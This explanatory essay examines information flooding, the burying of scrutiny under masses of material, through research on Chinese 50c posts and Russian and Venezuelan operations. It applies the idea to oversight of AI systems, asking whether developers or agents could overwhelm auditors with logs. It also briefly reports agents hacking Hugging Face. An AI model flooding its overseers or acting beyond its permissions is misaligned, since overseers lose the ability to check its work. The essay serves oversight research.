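# Information flooding as a way to suppress scrutiny of AI systems

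## What is information flooding, and how does it differ from hiding evidence?

Information flooding is a way of defeating an inquiry by supplying more plausible material than the investigators can examine. Concealment, the more familiar tactic, withholds material instead. If a company refuses to hand over a memo about a faulty product, the investigator has good reason to think the memo matters, knows who has it, and can ask a court to order its release. But if the company sends the memo along with a million other documents, it has complied, and the investigator can object only to the volume. One person reading 500 documents a day would need 2,000 working days, or about eight years, to finish.

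The term comes from research on censorship, particularly by Margaret Roberts, a political scientist who studies how the Chinese government controls what people read online.

### Fear, friction and flooding

Roberts (2017), in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, sorted the Chinese government's censorship methods into three groups. Fear is the threat of punishment, aimed mostly at journalists, activists and people with large followings. Friction makes information take more time, money or effort to reach. The standard example is the Great Firewall, which blocks selected foreign websites inside China. Anyone can get around it with a virtual private network (VPN), but setting one up is a nuisance, and in surveys only about 3 to 5 percent of urban residents report using one. Flooding is censorship through "distraction or dilution". The government leaves the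 unwelcome story in place and surrounds it with other material, such as social media posts that government workers write as if they were ordinary citizens (50c posts).

Roberts's definition of flooding has changed over time. *Fear, Friction, and Flooding* (Roberts, 2014), the doctoral dissertation that introduced the framework, defined it as making favoured information easy to get by collecting it, packaging it and putting it where people can hardly avoid it. By 2017, Roberts emphasised crowding out other information and making it harder for readers to tell good information from bad. On social media the two usually happen together, but in an investigation either can happen without the other. A company that gives a regulator one polished summary has made its own account easy to get without burying anything. If it sends a million unsorted files instead, it has buried the important ones without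 offering any account. For investigations, the later sense is the useful one, in which flooding means producing so much material that readers are distracted from what matters or cannot find it.

High volume alone does not make a tactic flooding. Attackers sometimes send a news website so much traffic that its pages stop loading, and Tech Policy Press' *How cyberattacks became a censorship tool* classifies this as friction. Such an attack prevents readers from reaching an article, whereas flooding leaves it accessible, although most readers don't reach it.

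A government that can delete a post still has a reason to bury it under other content instead, because people react badly to censorship they can see. In 2010, after Google stopped filtering its search results in China, the government slowed the company's services there. Most of the young Gmail users whom Roberts interviewed that summer had switched to Chinese providers, and many did not know that the government was behind the slow speeds. A minority knew and kept using Google in protest. In an experiment in Roberts's book *Censored* (2018), people who met a block page while trying to read an article were more likely to keep trying to read about its topic. Censorship through fear has to be visible, as Roberts explained in an interview with Chen (2020), *Molly Roberts on Censored*, because a threat only deters people who know what they are not supposed to say. Friction and flooding also work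 on people who do not notice them.

Flooding is probably easier to deny than friction, which leaves a trace, such as a missing post or a slow page, even if the reader blames a technical fault. Flooding only adds material, and that material may be true. Chinese propaganda documents that Roberts cites in the dissertation describe how a local government dealt with opposition to a chemical plant. Officials found scientific studies that predicted minimal environmental damage, gave them to as many newspapers as they could, and hired experts who agreed with them to post in online forums. They could do all of this without making a false statement. Releasing so much true information that the important part is hard to find is called over-disclosure, and the company with the million documents is a pure case of it.

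This also explains why flooding can thrive where censorship is illegal. Roberts told The Monkey Cage, a political science blog, that free-speech laws in many democracies constrain fear and friction, whereas flooding exploits the openness those laws protect.

The 2014 dissertation applies the theory to any organised group that needs public support, including companies. It names two conditions that decide whether such a group can control how hard information is to get. The first is whether outsiders could collect the same information themselves. A manufacturer, for instance, is the first to learn that its product is unsafe. The second is whether a rival has an interest in publishing it. In the case of Beijing's air pollution, neither condition favoured the government. It published readings lower than those of the US embassy and blocked the embassy's Twitter feed, but anyone could buy a monitor,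 and a Chinese organisation called Green Beagle eventually began reposting the embassy's figures on an unblocked site. AI developers fall between the manufacturer and the Beijing case. Outsiders can test a model once it is on sale, much as they can measure the air, but records of how the company trained the model, or of what the model did inside the company's own systems, are harder for outsiders to get, like the manufacturer's files.

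### Attention as the scarce resource

All of this rests on a premise that the economist Herbert Simon stated in a 1971 essay on the design of organisations, excerpted in Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015): "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention." Simon explained it with his neighbours' pet rabbits, which bred until the neighbourhood was full of them. Rabbits use up lettuce, and information likewise uses up the attention of whoever receives it.

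Simon argued that most of the cost of information falls on the recipient. He suggested that his friends work out what the *New York Times* cost them, including the hours they spent reading it. This gives an advantage to a sender who wants to exhaust a reader, because sending another thousand pages takes little effort and reading them takes days. Simon also argued that a new computer or department relieves an organisation's attention only if it takes in more information than it puts out. By that test, an automatic summariser helps if it reduces a thousand pages to ten and picks the right ten, while a monitoring tool that sends its users ten alerts for every event adds to the load.

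Roberts's findings may not carry over directly to investigators. Her theory is about people with jobs and families who have only a mild interest in politics, so a small inconvenience is enough to turn them away. Investigators are paid to look, and should be hard to put off with inconvenience alone. Roberts's own evidence suggests that friction tends to fail when people badly want to know something. For example, VPN use rose in the days after the 2015 explosion in Tianjin. But even a determined investigator has limited time, and a large enough delivery of documents can contain more than they are able to read.

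### Distraction, dilution and delay

Distraction draws the audience's attention away from what the sender wants ignored. It requires only something more attractive or more urgent, not a large volume of material. It is the main danger for casual readers, but it can also work on professionals, for example when a company volunteers an alarming but minor fault and investigators spend their first month on it.

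Dilution makes a relevant document harder to find by reducing its share of the whole. If a collection holds *N* documents, of which *k* are relevant, a reader who has time for *n* chosen at random can expect to see *nk/N* relevant ones. Suppose a company hands over a million documents that include a single relevant memo. An investigator who reads 500 a day for 100 days, choosing at random, has a 5 percent chance of finding it. If the company had sent only 50,000 documents, the same effort would have found it for certain. Real investigators search instead of picking at random, and a good search term can undo most of the dilution unless the padding is full of the same words.

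Delay means that the inquiry runs out of time. It can succeed even when search works perfectly, because someone still has to read the results, check them and ask follow-up questions before a legal deadline passes or the evidence stops being useful. Simon mentioned a rule he learned from his father, never to sign in the presence of a salesman, which gives the buyer time to find the flaw in a fast talker's argument. Many investigators are not free to wait like this, and outsiders may not notice when they run out of time. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output, argues that overloaded institutions keep approving submissions at the usual rate after they have stopped properly examining them.

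### Who examines AI systems, and what they read

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that has learned to produce text from a vast body of existing text. An AI agent is an LLM with access to tools, such as a web browser, that works through a task by repeatedly planning a step, carrying it out and observing the result. An operator is the company or person that develops, deploys or runs such a system. An overseer is anyone who examines the system or its operator, including regulators, auditors, outside evaluators, courts, journalists and the operator's own safety team.

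Some of what overseers read was written for people. Developers publish safety reports on how they tested a new model and incident reports on what went wrong with an old one, and lawsuits add court filings and internal emails. Activity logs and transcripts of agents' work accumulate automatically, whether or not anyone plans to read them. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) call the full record of an agent's run a trace. It contains the agent's inputs, intermediate reasoning, tool calls and their results, and they regard it as the primary record for oversight and for reconstructing events afterwards.

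Researchers disagree about whether this abundance helps. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) says it is an advantage because extensive logs and written reasoning make an AI system's work easier to audit than the same work by a person, who leaves far fewer records. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes the same material as a large, mixed stream of information that a supervisor has to keep in mind while the agent runs. Both can be right, because a complete log is excellent evidence if the overseer already knows which hour to look at, but much less useful otherwise.

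In the summer of 2026, agents at the AI company OpenAI coordinated a hack, lasting several days, of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three outside researchers then worked on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. Two came from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from the safety organisation Redwood Research. They had to cover a period three times as long, which Redwood Research's web version gives as June 26 to July 13. METR acknowledges in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* that a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months. The published report opens by stating that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions. That statement guards against concealment,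 but it would be true however few of the relevant records the investigators had read.

### Who sends the flood, and whether anyone meant to

An operator under investigation is in much the same position as the company with the memo. It knows what the inquiry is after, has lawyers, and decides what to hand over and in what order. An AI system is a less familiar source of flooding. Overseers learn what an agent did largely from the text it generated while working, so an agent that generated far more text, or far more tangled text, would be harder to check. The operator's own staff are usually the first to face that text, so a company that might flood a regulator could also struggle to read its own agents' traces.

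Flooding can happen without anyone intending it. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) studies public bodies that receive applications, complaints and lawsuits prepared with AI. It defines flooding as a surge in the volume or complexity of requests that is caused by AI agents and substantially strains the service. The definition doesn't include motive, and most of the people behind such a surge presumably want a benefit or a refund. Long before AI agents, when Boston introduced an app for requesting city services, reports rose by 33 percent simply because reporting had become easier, which made more work for the city.

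Schmitz and colleagues also distinguish quantitative flooding, a rise in the number of items, from qualitative flooding, a rise in the length or complexity of each item. A cap on the number of requests does not prevent qualitative flooding, such as requests that triple in length.

In adversarial flooding, the sender deliberately tries to mislead or incapacitate the reviewer. To the reviewer, it can look identical to unintentional flooding. Schmitz and colleagues give the example of vexatious litigants, who overwhelm a court with large numbers of meritless claims, each of which they are entitled to file. With AI agents, unintentional flooding may well be more common. Reid and colleagues list it as a risk in its own right, in which agents act faster and on a larger scale than human reviewers can meaningfully scrutinise.

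A flood of material takes up the same amount of a reviewer's time whether or not anyone planned it. A penalty may deter a company from burying a memo on purpose, but it won't prevent an accidental surge. Because accidental surges happen, someone can also pass off a deliberate one as an accident. It is unclear whether an AI developer or an AI system could block oversight this way, and whether overseers with a fixed amount of attention could recognise the attempt in time to respond.

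## How does the Chinese government flood social media, and how was this established?

The best-documented case of flooding is the Chinese government's use of 50c posts, named after a rumour that their writers were paid 50 Chinese cents (about eight US cents) per post. *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2017) was the first large-scale study to establish who writes these posts, what they contain and when they appear. Its results contradicted what most observers believed, and what the researchers themselves had believed when they started.

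### The belief that 50c posts argue

Journalists and most scholars thought that the writers, popularly known as the "50-cent party", argued with the government's critics. Estimates of their number ranged from 250,000 to 2 million. Chinese social media users also thought the writers argued with critics. King and colleagues examined 128 posts by people whom other users had accused of being members, and 65 percent of the posts either argued about a controversial issue or taunted foreign countries. But the accusers had no better evidence than anyone else. They accused a comedian, a lawyer and a former chief economist of the World Bank, among others.

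Yang, Yang and Wilson (2015), in *Penny for Your Thoughts*, tried to find the writers of 50c posts statistically. They collected 26 million messages from Sina Weibo, a Chinese service similar to Twitter. The messages covered a year from August 2012 and came from 2,066 politically active celebrities and the people who commented on their posts. The researchers had no confirmed 50c post to learn from, so they guessed that people working to the same orders would write similar messages and discuss politics more than other users.

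They therefore dropped everyone with fewer than ten messages, which left 470,000 users, and grouped these by similarity of wording. They discarded small groups and spammers, then kept the groups whose messages used the most political vocabulary. This left 290 users. The researchers read everything these users had written and found 75 who supported the government, but no sign of coordination among them. They concluded that either the 50-cent party had not been active on Weibo that year or the published estimates of its size were vastly inflated.

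### The Zhanggong emails

In December 2014 an anonymous blogger released two years of email from the Internet Propaganda Office of Zhanggong, an urban district of about 470,000 people in the southern province of Jiangxi. In many of the emails, government workers claimed credit for posts they had made on the office's instructions. For the first time, researchers had 50c posts whose origin they knew.

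The emails were public and journalists had quoted a few, but nobody had analysed the whole archive. Someone reading 500 documents a day could open all 2,341 emails within a week, but the attachments made the archive hard to analyse. Workers had sent in their posts as screenshots, Word files, spreadsheets and slides, often many to an email, with links to material elsewhere. King and colleagues judged the archive too large to read by hand and too varied for existing software, so they combined extensive hand-coding with text-extraction tools they adapted to these files. They recovered 43,757 posts from 1,208 of the emails. An investigator who obtains a company's internal records could face the same problem, even if nobody at the company made the files difficult on purpose.

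More than 200 government agencies produced 99.3 percent of the posts. The propaganda office wrote about a fifth, and the rest came from offices such as the commerce bureau, the tax bureau, the sports bureau and the district court. The researchers found no evidence that anyone received 50 cents, or any extra pay. They guess that posting was part of the job or helped in performance reviews.

The researchers first sorted 200 randomly chosen posts by hand. None argued with anyone or taunted a foreign country. If even 5 percent of the archive did so, a random sample of 200 would include no such posts only about once in 28,500 tries (0.95 to the power of 200). They then used a statistical method called ReadMe to estimate each category's share of the full archive directly, without labelling every post and counting the labels. Counting labels can give badly wrong totals if the labelling errors lean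 in one direction.

About 80 percent of the posts were what the researchers call cheerleading, meaning patriotic slogans, inspirational sayings and tributes to heroes. A typical example is "Many revolutionary martyrs fought bravely to create the blessed life we have today!" Another 14 percent offered uncontroversial praise or suggestions, such as gratitude for a programme that replaced mud-brick houses. A deliberate search of the remaining posts found a few arguments. In one, the writer disputed a commentator's claim that $600,000 buys a villa in New York, saying the villa was a warehouse more than four hours' drive from the city.

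### Bursts, and what they were for

The posts came in bursts. The eight largest contain about 35,000 posts, four-fifths of the archive. The biggest, with more than 18,000, praised martyrs and veterans around Qingming, a spring festival that honours the dead and has a history of protest. Other bursts coincided with party meetings and a new public holiday for martyrs.

Two bursts of posts followed violence in Xinjiang, in China's far west. At 5:30 pm on the day of the 2013 riots in Shanshan, the Zhanggong office circulated an email that picked out three popular posts about Xinjiang and described the events as terrorism. By 8 pm the office was reporting to the city government that it had created hundreds of posts on subjects such as local economic development and President Xi Jinping's "China Dream" slogan.

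King and colleagues infer that the government floods social media to distract people. In an interview with Harvard Magazine, King compared this to ending a family fight by suggesting that everyone go out for ice cream. Arguing back would keep people talking about the subject. The researchers also think the government has reasons to leave ordinary criticism alone, because the leadership can learn from complaints which local officials are doing badly. They think it wants to stop discussion that could bring a crowd into the street.

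The Shanshan emails are good evidence for this, but much of the timing of the other posts has a more ordinary explanation. The political scientist Rongbin Han had argued that propaganda workers with little incentive to persuade anyone fall back on official slogans. Officials who post about martyrs on Martyrs' Day could be doing the same. King and colleagues reply that holidays and political meetings are also when the authorities most fear protest. That may be true, but by this reasoning posts on almost any important date in the official calendar could count as evidence of distraction. The two bursts that followed violence contain about 4,600 posts, roughly a tenth of the archive.

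They also considered whether the posts were meant to dilute negative opinion, but thought it unlikely because a post about martyrs does not change the balance of praise and criticism on any particular issue. Thousands of such posts would still dilute news of a riot, whatever the intent.

### From one district to the rest of China

Because Zhanggong's workers might have reported only their most cheerful posts, the researchers also downloaded all 167,977 posts from the 498 Weibo accounts they could identify from the emails. Cheerleading made up 51 percent of these, a smaller share than in the reported posts, but argument still made up only 6 percent.

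Some of the accounts belonged to real people who mixed 50c posts with funny videos and news about their children. Others used made-up names and existed almost entirely for 50c posts. King and colleagues called these exclusive accounts, and looked for a way to find more of them in places where nobody had leaked anything. They settled on two rules:

- The account has commented on or forwarded a post from the local government's own Weibo account.
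- It has ten or fewer followers.

An account with so few followers can still reach many people by commenting on popular posts. Neither rule depends on what the account writes, which was essential because the researchers wanted to measure that content. Of the 498 known accounts, 202 met both rules, and their posts were broadly similar in content to those of the other 296.

In Zhanggong the rules picked out 1,031 accounts, of which 829 did not appear in the emails. To study the rest of the country, the researchers randomly chose 100 of the 1,338 counties, out of China's 2,862, that had a structure like Zhanggong's. They sampled up to 200 posts from each county government's account, listed the accounts that had commented on or forwarded them, and kept those with ten or fewer followers.

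| Posts examined | Cheerleading | Uncontroversial praise or suggestions | Factual reporting | Argument or taunting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By people accused of being 50c | 5% | 22% | 8% | 65% |
| In the leaked emails | about 80% | 14% | few | almost none |
| On all 498 leaked Weibo accounts | 51% | 23% | 20% | 6% |
| On Zhanggong accounts found by the rules | 57% | 22% | 16% | 4% |
| On accounts in 100 other counties | 64% | 9% | 18% | 8% |

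The percentages leave out advertisements and other irrelevant posts, and rounding keeps some rows from adding up to 100.

People who comment on a government's page tend to like that government, so the accounts that the rules identified as 50c might belong to ordinary supporters. The researchers tested this with a survey. Posing as fellow users, they sent private messages to accounts they had predicted were 50c and complimented the owner on an inspiring comment. They then asked, in their English version, "do you have any public opinion guidance management, or online commenting experience?" These are the government's own terms for the work and, unlike "50c", are not insulting.

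About 6.5 percent of the people they contacted replied. Among the accounts predicted to be 50c, 59 percent said yes. Among people whom the emails had identified as 50c writers, 57 percent said yes to the same question. The team also asked a random sample of users who had more than ten followers and did not engage with government accounts. Presumably almost none of these users were 50c writers, and 19 percent said yes.

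By a rough calculation, these figures fit the claim that all the predicted accounts were 50c. If a fraction *p* of them were, and 50c members and other people said yes at the same rates as in the comparison groups, the percentage saying yes would be 57*p* + 19(1 − *p*). Setting this equal to 59 gives a *p* of about 1.05, slightly above the maximum possible value of 1. But the team kept its sample size secret to protect the people involved, so outsiders cannot calculate how far below 1 the true fraction might be.

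The dates on which people opened the accounts also suggest that the government directed the posting. In late February 2014, Xi told a meeting of senior officials to get better at guiding opinion online. Zhanggong's 50c writers, who had been opening about eight accounts a month, opened 156 that month. New accounts that the researchers had predicted were 50c rose from an average of 19 a month to 41 in the month after the meeting and 174 in the month after that. Ordinary supporters would have had little reason to join then.

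The second worry is that the rules could miss some government posters, and the survey does not help resolve it. The rules would not identify a government employee who spent the day attacking dissidents and never visited a government page. The leaked accounts provide slight evidence of this problem, since argument and taunting made up 11 percent of posts on the accounts that failed the rules and 5 percent on those that met them. King and colleagues acknowledge that the police and the Communist Youth League may run separate operations with different content. Their finding that 50c posts avoid argument is therefore well supported for local propaganda offices, but less well supported for the Chinese state as a whole.

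In 2016 a journalist obtained a draft of the study, and thousands of news outlets covered it. The *Global Times*, a newspaper belonging to the Communist Party's *People's Daily*, then ran an editorial in Chinese defending "public opinion guidance" as necessary. It summarised the findings and disputed almost none of them, though it implied that the researchers had confused official posts with those of unauthorised groups. The researchers treat the editorial as tacit confirmation. It is decent evidence that the operation exists, but weak evidence for any particular number in the study.

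Yang and colleagues found nothing partly because they searched for political vocabulary, whereas most 50c posts are about heroes, holidays and loving China. They also looked only at posts by celebrities and the comments beneath them, but about half of the leaked posts with a known location were on government websites. Reading individual posts more carefully would not have helped much, since any patriotic person might thank the revolutionary martyrs. Researchers identified the writers by how their accounts behaved, and they knew which behaviour to look for only because someone had leaked the emails.

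### The estimate of 448 million posts a year

King and colleagues estimated that the government produces 448 million 50c posts a year. They got there in four steps.

1. The emails contain 30,215 posts from the year beginning 11 February 2013. But only 202 of Zhanggong's 1,031 exclusive accounts appear in the emails, so the researchers assumed that the emails contain the same fraction of the district's posts. That gives 30,215 × 1,031 / 202, or about 154,000 posts.
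2. About 62 percent of the district's 468,461 residents used the internet, if Zhanggong matched the national rate for cities. Dividing the posts by the number of users gives 0.531 posts per user.
3. National rates of internet use imply about 20 million users in Jiangxi province. At 0.531 posts each, the province produced 10.65 million posts.
4. The researchers divided those 10.65 million posts by 14.68 million Jiangxi internet users, which gives 0.7255 per user. Multiplying by China's 617.58 million users gives 448 million.

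The third and fourth steps are inconsistent because one uses about 20 million internet users for Jiangxi and the other uses 14.68 million. If both steps use the same figure, whichever it is, the rate stays at 0.531 and the national total comes to about 328 million.

The larger uncertainty is whether one district in one year is representative of the country. The calculation multiplies Zhanggong's total by about 2,900. Zhanggong lies in an area that the Communists governed in the early 1930s, so it has an unusual amount of revolutionary history to commemorate. The choice of year also matters, because the Qingming burst of 2013 supplied about 60 percent of the 30,215 posts. The last nine and a half months of the archive contain only 13,542 posts. At that rate, the same method would have produced a national figure a little over half as large.

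Another weakness is that the first step assumes all 829 additional accounts were 50c, and that accounts missing from the emails were as active as those in them. The researchers gave no margin of error, but they set out their assumptions so that others could change them. The evidence probably supports no estimate more precise than "hundreds of millions".

They also wrote that the government fabricates about one in every 178 posts on commercial social media. They got this figure by dividing roughly 80 billion commercial posts a year by all 448 million 50c posts. But by their own estimate, more than half of the 50c posts went to government sites, and only 212 million to commercial ones. Dividing by 212 million gives about one in 380.

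Either share would be too small to bury anything if the posts were spread evenly over the year, so their timing matters. Zhanggong's leaked posts average 67 a day, but the burst after the Shanshan riots contained 1,100, more than two weeks' normal output. If workers across the country made four-fifths of their 212 million commercial posts on the same 20 days, they would account for about one post in 26 on those days, and for far more of what people saw on the pages the workers chose. On a county government's website, where few other people comment, a few hundred posts could fill the page. Similarly, a company could send a regulator very little for most of the year and still overwhelm it in the week before a hearing.

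### Whether AI now writes the posts

King and colleagues searched the 2013 and 2014 material extensively for signs of bots and concluded that a person had written each post. Since then, commercial software has taken over much of the organising. *Outsourcing Influence* (Ohlberg, 2026) describes many Chinese companies competing to sell opinion monitoring and commenting systems to government bodies, including courts, hospitals and tax offices. One product, Army Dog, lets an administrator assign tasks to commenters, distribute talking points, coordinate timing and track what each person has posted. Public tenders record some of this trade, and ChinaFile's *Message Control* analysed about 3,100 procurement notices and related documents from 2007 to 2020.

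Most of these systems still depend on people, according to Ohlberg, and fully autonomous ones seem to be largely in testing. One likely reason is that the Chinese government has plenty of people. The Communist Youth League alone organises about 20 million part-time volunteers. If they wrote all 448 million posts, each would write about 22 a year. Commenters who can write convincingly in foreign languages are much scarcer, so large language models help companies more on foreign social media.

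The most detailed evidence of an attempt to automate the whole process concerns GoLaxy, a Beijing company with ties to the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Vanderbilt University's *AI propaganda has arrived* (2025) announced that two of the university's professors had uncovered nearly 400 pages of documents suggesting that GoLaxy had run sophisticated AI-driven campaigns in Hong Kong and Taiwan. In Ohlberg's more cautious reading, the documents show the company experimenting with systems that automatically produce and spread comments, reposts and likes, but other researchers found that the fake accounts in its files were at an early stage and did not yet seem to be running sophisticated campaigns.

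OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) provides evidence of AI use in flooding itself. The company banned a ChatGPT user associated with Chinese law enforcement who had asked the model to polish status reports on "cyber special operations". The user mentioned more than 100 tactics, including flooding conversations critical of the Communist Party with favourable or irrelevant content. The reports described 300 operators in a single province and millions of posts on Chinese networks. They also mentioned experiments with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, Chinese models that anyone can download and run on their own computers. OpenAI could match some claims to real online activity, such as a rare hashtag, but could not confirm the use of these models. Other tactics, including trolling dissidents and spreading false claims about them, are very different from cheerleading, which makes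 it more likely that the police follow a different approach from the propaganda offices.

The operation drew little attention on Western platforms. By the user's own count, one unit made more than 50,000 posts across over 200 platforms, and fewer than 150 of those posts received more than 300 shares or comments. A flood can succeed despite low engagement if its purpose is to take up space, but many of these posts had so few views that they probably never reached a real reader.

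A later report, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), shows operators using a model to write in bulk. One group, probably in China, asked the model for set numbers of short, colloquial comments. One of its members called the accounts a "water army", a common Chinese term for coordinated accounts that swamp a platform. Another group, which seems to have worked for a private company with provincial governments as clients, asked for code to automate logins and manage activity across several platforms. Most of the posts OpenAI found from the two groups attracted little or no engagement.

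Some operators may want AI for something other than posting in volume. Two Six Technologies' *More Sophistication, Less Slop*, a contractor's analysis of pro-Russian and pro-Chinese accounts on X from 2024 to 2026, found that the accounts were behaving more like people and using AI for images and translation rather than for quantity. The second group in the June report partly fits this description, since its internal plan for Facebook called for believable personas that would last. On a foreign platform that deletes fake accounts, a smaller number of convincing ones may be more useful than a flood.

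Automation could also work against the Chinese state inside China, where the state has less to fear from the platforms. In *China's internet police losing man-versus-machine duel on social media*, Stephen Chen reported on a paper by Chinese police researchers that found political bots were exhausting the country's human censors. Chen wrote that the authorities might respond with their own automated accounts.

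None of this work measures how many domestic 50c posts AI now writes. Measuring that would probably take another archive like the emails from Zhanggong's propaganda office. Workers who flood social media still have to report what they have done to their superiors, and the ChatGPT user's status reports exposed the police operation much as the emails exposed the propaganda office. If that user had polished the reports with a model on a local computer, OpenAI would not have seen them.

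## Does state flooding change what people read and discuss?

The 50c emails are good evidence that a government floods social media, but not that the flooding works. The researchers who analysed them expected huge bursts of irrelevant posts to distract people at least a little, but acknowledged that they could not measure how much and suggested that others run experiments. Most researchers who have studied other governments also measured the senders' activity, such as how often they posted and on what subjects. One study, of Russian blog comments, estimates an effect on what people discussed. The evidence on whether flooding changes what people read is even weaker.

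### How Russian trolls changed the subject

Sobolev (2019), in *Dictators in the Spotlight*, studied trolls whom the Russian government had allegedly hired to pose as ordinary users of LiveJournal, a blogging platform popular with the government's opponents. In early 2015 the newspaper *Novaya Gazeta* published the account names of 700 of them. Sobolev collected every post found to have comments from these accounts, about 180,000 posts with seven million comments in total. The trolls had written almost 45 percent of the posts, and news outlets' automated accounts had written another 7 percent. Of the roughly 80,000 remaining posts, about 12,000 concerned Russia's conflicts with Ukraine and the West, and 8,000 concerned its economic crisis.

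One discussion began when Andrei Kuraev, an Orthodox deacon, complained that Russia's ban on European food would make it harder to get olives for Lent. A troll replied that Crimea, which Russia had recently annexed, was a perfect place to grow them. The reply could help the government either by diverting people from criticism to a discussion of how to grow olives, or by getting them to discuss the benefits of annexing Crimea, which would promote the government's message.

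To measure either effect, Sobolev had to estimate what each discussion would have done without the troll. Comparing the comments before and after is not enough, because conversations drift anyway and trolls might choose ones that are already drifting in a convenient direction. The method had four steps:

1. Remove the trolls' own comments, so that only other people's remain.
2. Combine these into half-hour blocks, usually ten before the first troll comment and ten after it.
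3. Estimate how much of each block belongs to the critical topic that dominated before the troll arrived. Sobolev used software that groups words which tend to occur together. The critical political topic included "war", "Donbas" and "Boeing", and the pro-government one included "Crimea", "great" and "peace".
4. Fit one curve to the blocks before the troll's arrival and another to the blocks after it. The gap between the curves at the moment of arrival is the estimated effect.

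The first curve represents the discussion without a troll. Suppose the critical topic's share had climbed steadily from 50 to 60 percent by the time the troll arrived, then dropped to 45 percent and stayed there. Comparing the averages before and after would give a fall of 10 points, from 55 to 45. The gap when the troll arrived is 15 points, which is a better estimate because the share had been rising.

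Sobolev's actual estimate for political discussions was also a fall of 15 points. The critical topic had been gaining ground before the troll arrived, and afterwards it stayed level. The pro-government topic gained only about 1 percent, so the trolls drew people away from the critical topic without interesting them in the government's alternative. The trolls had no apparent effect on discussions of the economy. Sobolev concludes that it is harder to distract people from economic grievances than from ideological ones. That seems plausible, since people can see prices rising without reading about it in a blog.

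These estimates depend on the trolls arriving at effectively random moments within a short window. According to leaked documents, they worked fixed shifts and had to comment on many posts a day, which left little time to wait for the right moment. Their first comments were also spread almost evenly through the discussions. But if bursts of criticism tended to attract trolls, the method would overstate the trolls' effect, because bursts usually fade on their own.

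Sobolev tested two other explanations. One was that any newcomer changes a conversation, so Sobolev repeated the analysis with randomly chosen ordinary participants in place of the trolls, and found no effect on average. The other was that the leaked list was incomplete and that some of the "ordinary" comments therefore came from trolls. To check this, Sobolev trained a model to recognise trolls from their posts and applied it to 650 other participants, fewer than 3 percent of whom scored above 50 percent.

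The 15-point fall is therefore decent evidence that trolls can divert a discussion, but it is based on word counts. If people stopped writing about the war to insult the troll, the critical topic would shrink even if nobody had lost interest in it. The earlier criticism also stayed on the page, where readers could scroll up to see it. Sobolev studied people who commented, not the larger audience who only read, and did not measure whether anyone changed their opinions or stayed home from a protest.

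Sobolev also measured the effect of a troll turning up, not the effect of many comments. One remark about Crimean olives can change the subject without burying anything, so the result supports distraction but provides little evidence about dilution. The researchers who studied the 50c posts thought that arguing back would keep people on the subject. Sobolev's result complicates that reasoning, because the Russian trolls did argue, but a popular tactic was to ask "What about the US?", which starts an argument about something else.

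### Floods that follow protests

Stukal, Sanovich and colleagues (2022) examined in *Why Botter* whether pro-government accounts post more when the opposition is active. They collected 32 million tweets about Russian politics from 2015 to 2018 and identified 1,516 pro-government bots, which are accounts run by software without continuing human help. They then looked at days when at least 1,000 people protested in the street, and at 24 other days when a group of 15 opposition and independent media accounts tweeted at least five times as much as usual.

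On average, each bot posted about one extra tweet on days of heavy opposition tweeting and about a quarter of a tweet extra on protest days. The bots also retweeted a wider range of accounts. The researchers call this flooding, because a feed full of assorted news makes it harder to follow any one story. About half of the extra tweets on days of heavy opposition tweeting mentioned President Putin, but during street protests the bots mentioned him less than usual.

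Stukal and colleagues describe one extra tweet as a small effect, but it may be a large change for the bots. They posted just over a million tweets in the collection, or roughly half a tweet per bot per day if all were active for the full four years. For readers, the change was probably small. The 1,516 bots together added about 1,500 tweets a day to a collection that averages about 22,000, which lowers the share of everything else by about 6 percent. The real flood was probably larger, since other estimates put the number of pro-government bots at around 30,000. But opponents of the government had bots too. In earlier work on the same period, members of the team classified 27 percent of political bots as pro-government and 24 percent as friendly to its opponents.

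The researchers did not measure whether the bots changed what people read or their willingness to protest. NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, where several of them worked, summarised the study under the title *How Pro-Regime Bots are Used in Russia to Demobilize Opposition* (2022), which is easy to misread as a finding that the bots succeeded. The timing also doesn't prove that the people running the bots thought they were working. The researchers point out that businesspeople and politicians may run bots to show loyalty, and that a crisis is a good time to be seen doing so or to ask for more funding. A flood could therefore continue for years because it impresses its funders, even if it has little effect on the public.

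Politicians can do something similar under their own names. *Elites Tweet to Get Feet Off the Streets* (Munger, Bonneau and colleagues, 2018) analysed more than 100,000 tweets by 121 members of Venezuela's National Assembly from December 2013 to May 2014. That period includes three months of protests aimed at removing President Nicolás Maduro. For each day, the researchers estimated the proportion *p* of each side's tweets on each topic, then measured the spread by summing −*p* log₂ *p* over all topics. A side that tweets about a single topic scores 0, and each doubling of the number of equally popular topics adds 1, so four topics score 2.

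Before the protests, Maduro's supporters and the opposition were both narrowing the focus of their tweets. When the protests reached Caracas on 12 February, his supporters began to tweet about more topics, while the opposition continued to narrow its focus. Government legislators also promoted long hashtags on other themes, such as one telling "gringos and fascists" to show respect. This fits a strategy of making the protesters' complaints look like one conversation among many.

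Opposition legislators sent about 40 percent more tweets than government legislators over the period, and they covered a wider range of topics even after government legislators broadened theirs. Government tweets were becoming more focused again by mid-March and returned to their earlier level of focus around 10 April. The protesters' blockades stayed up until the authorities removed them on 8 May. Munger and colleagues set out to identify the government's strategy, and their data cannot show whether the tweets drew anyone's attention away from the protests.

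### Entertainment before an election

Flooding social media in a foreign country is harder for a state, because it does not control the platform and has to compete with everyone else who posts there. Cirone and Hobbs (2022), in *Asymmetric flooding as a tool for foreign influence on social media*, examined tweets by the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation whose staff posed as Americans before the 2016 presidential election. Some pretended to be conservatives who supported Donald Trump, and others to be liberals, who posted largely about the Black Lives Matter movement.

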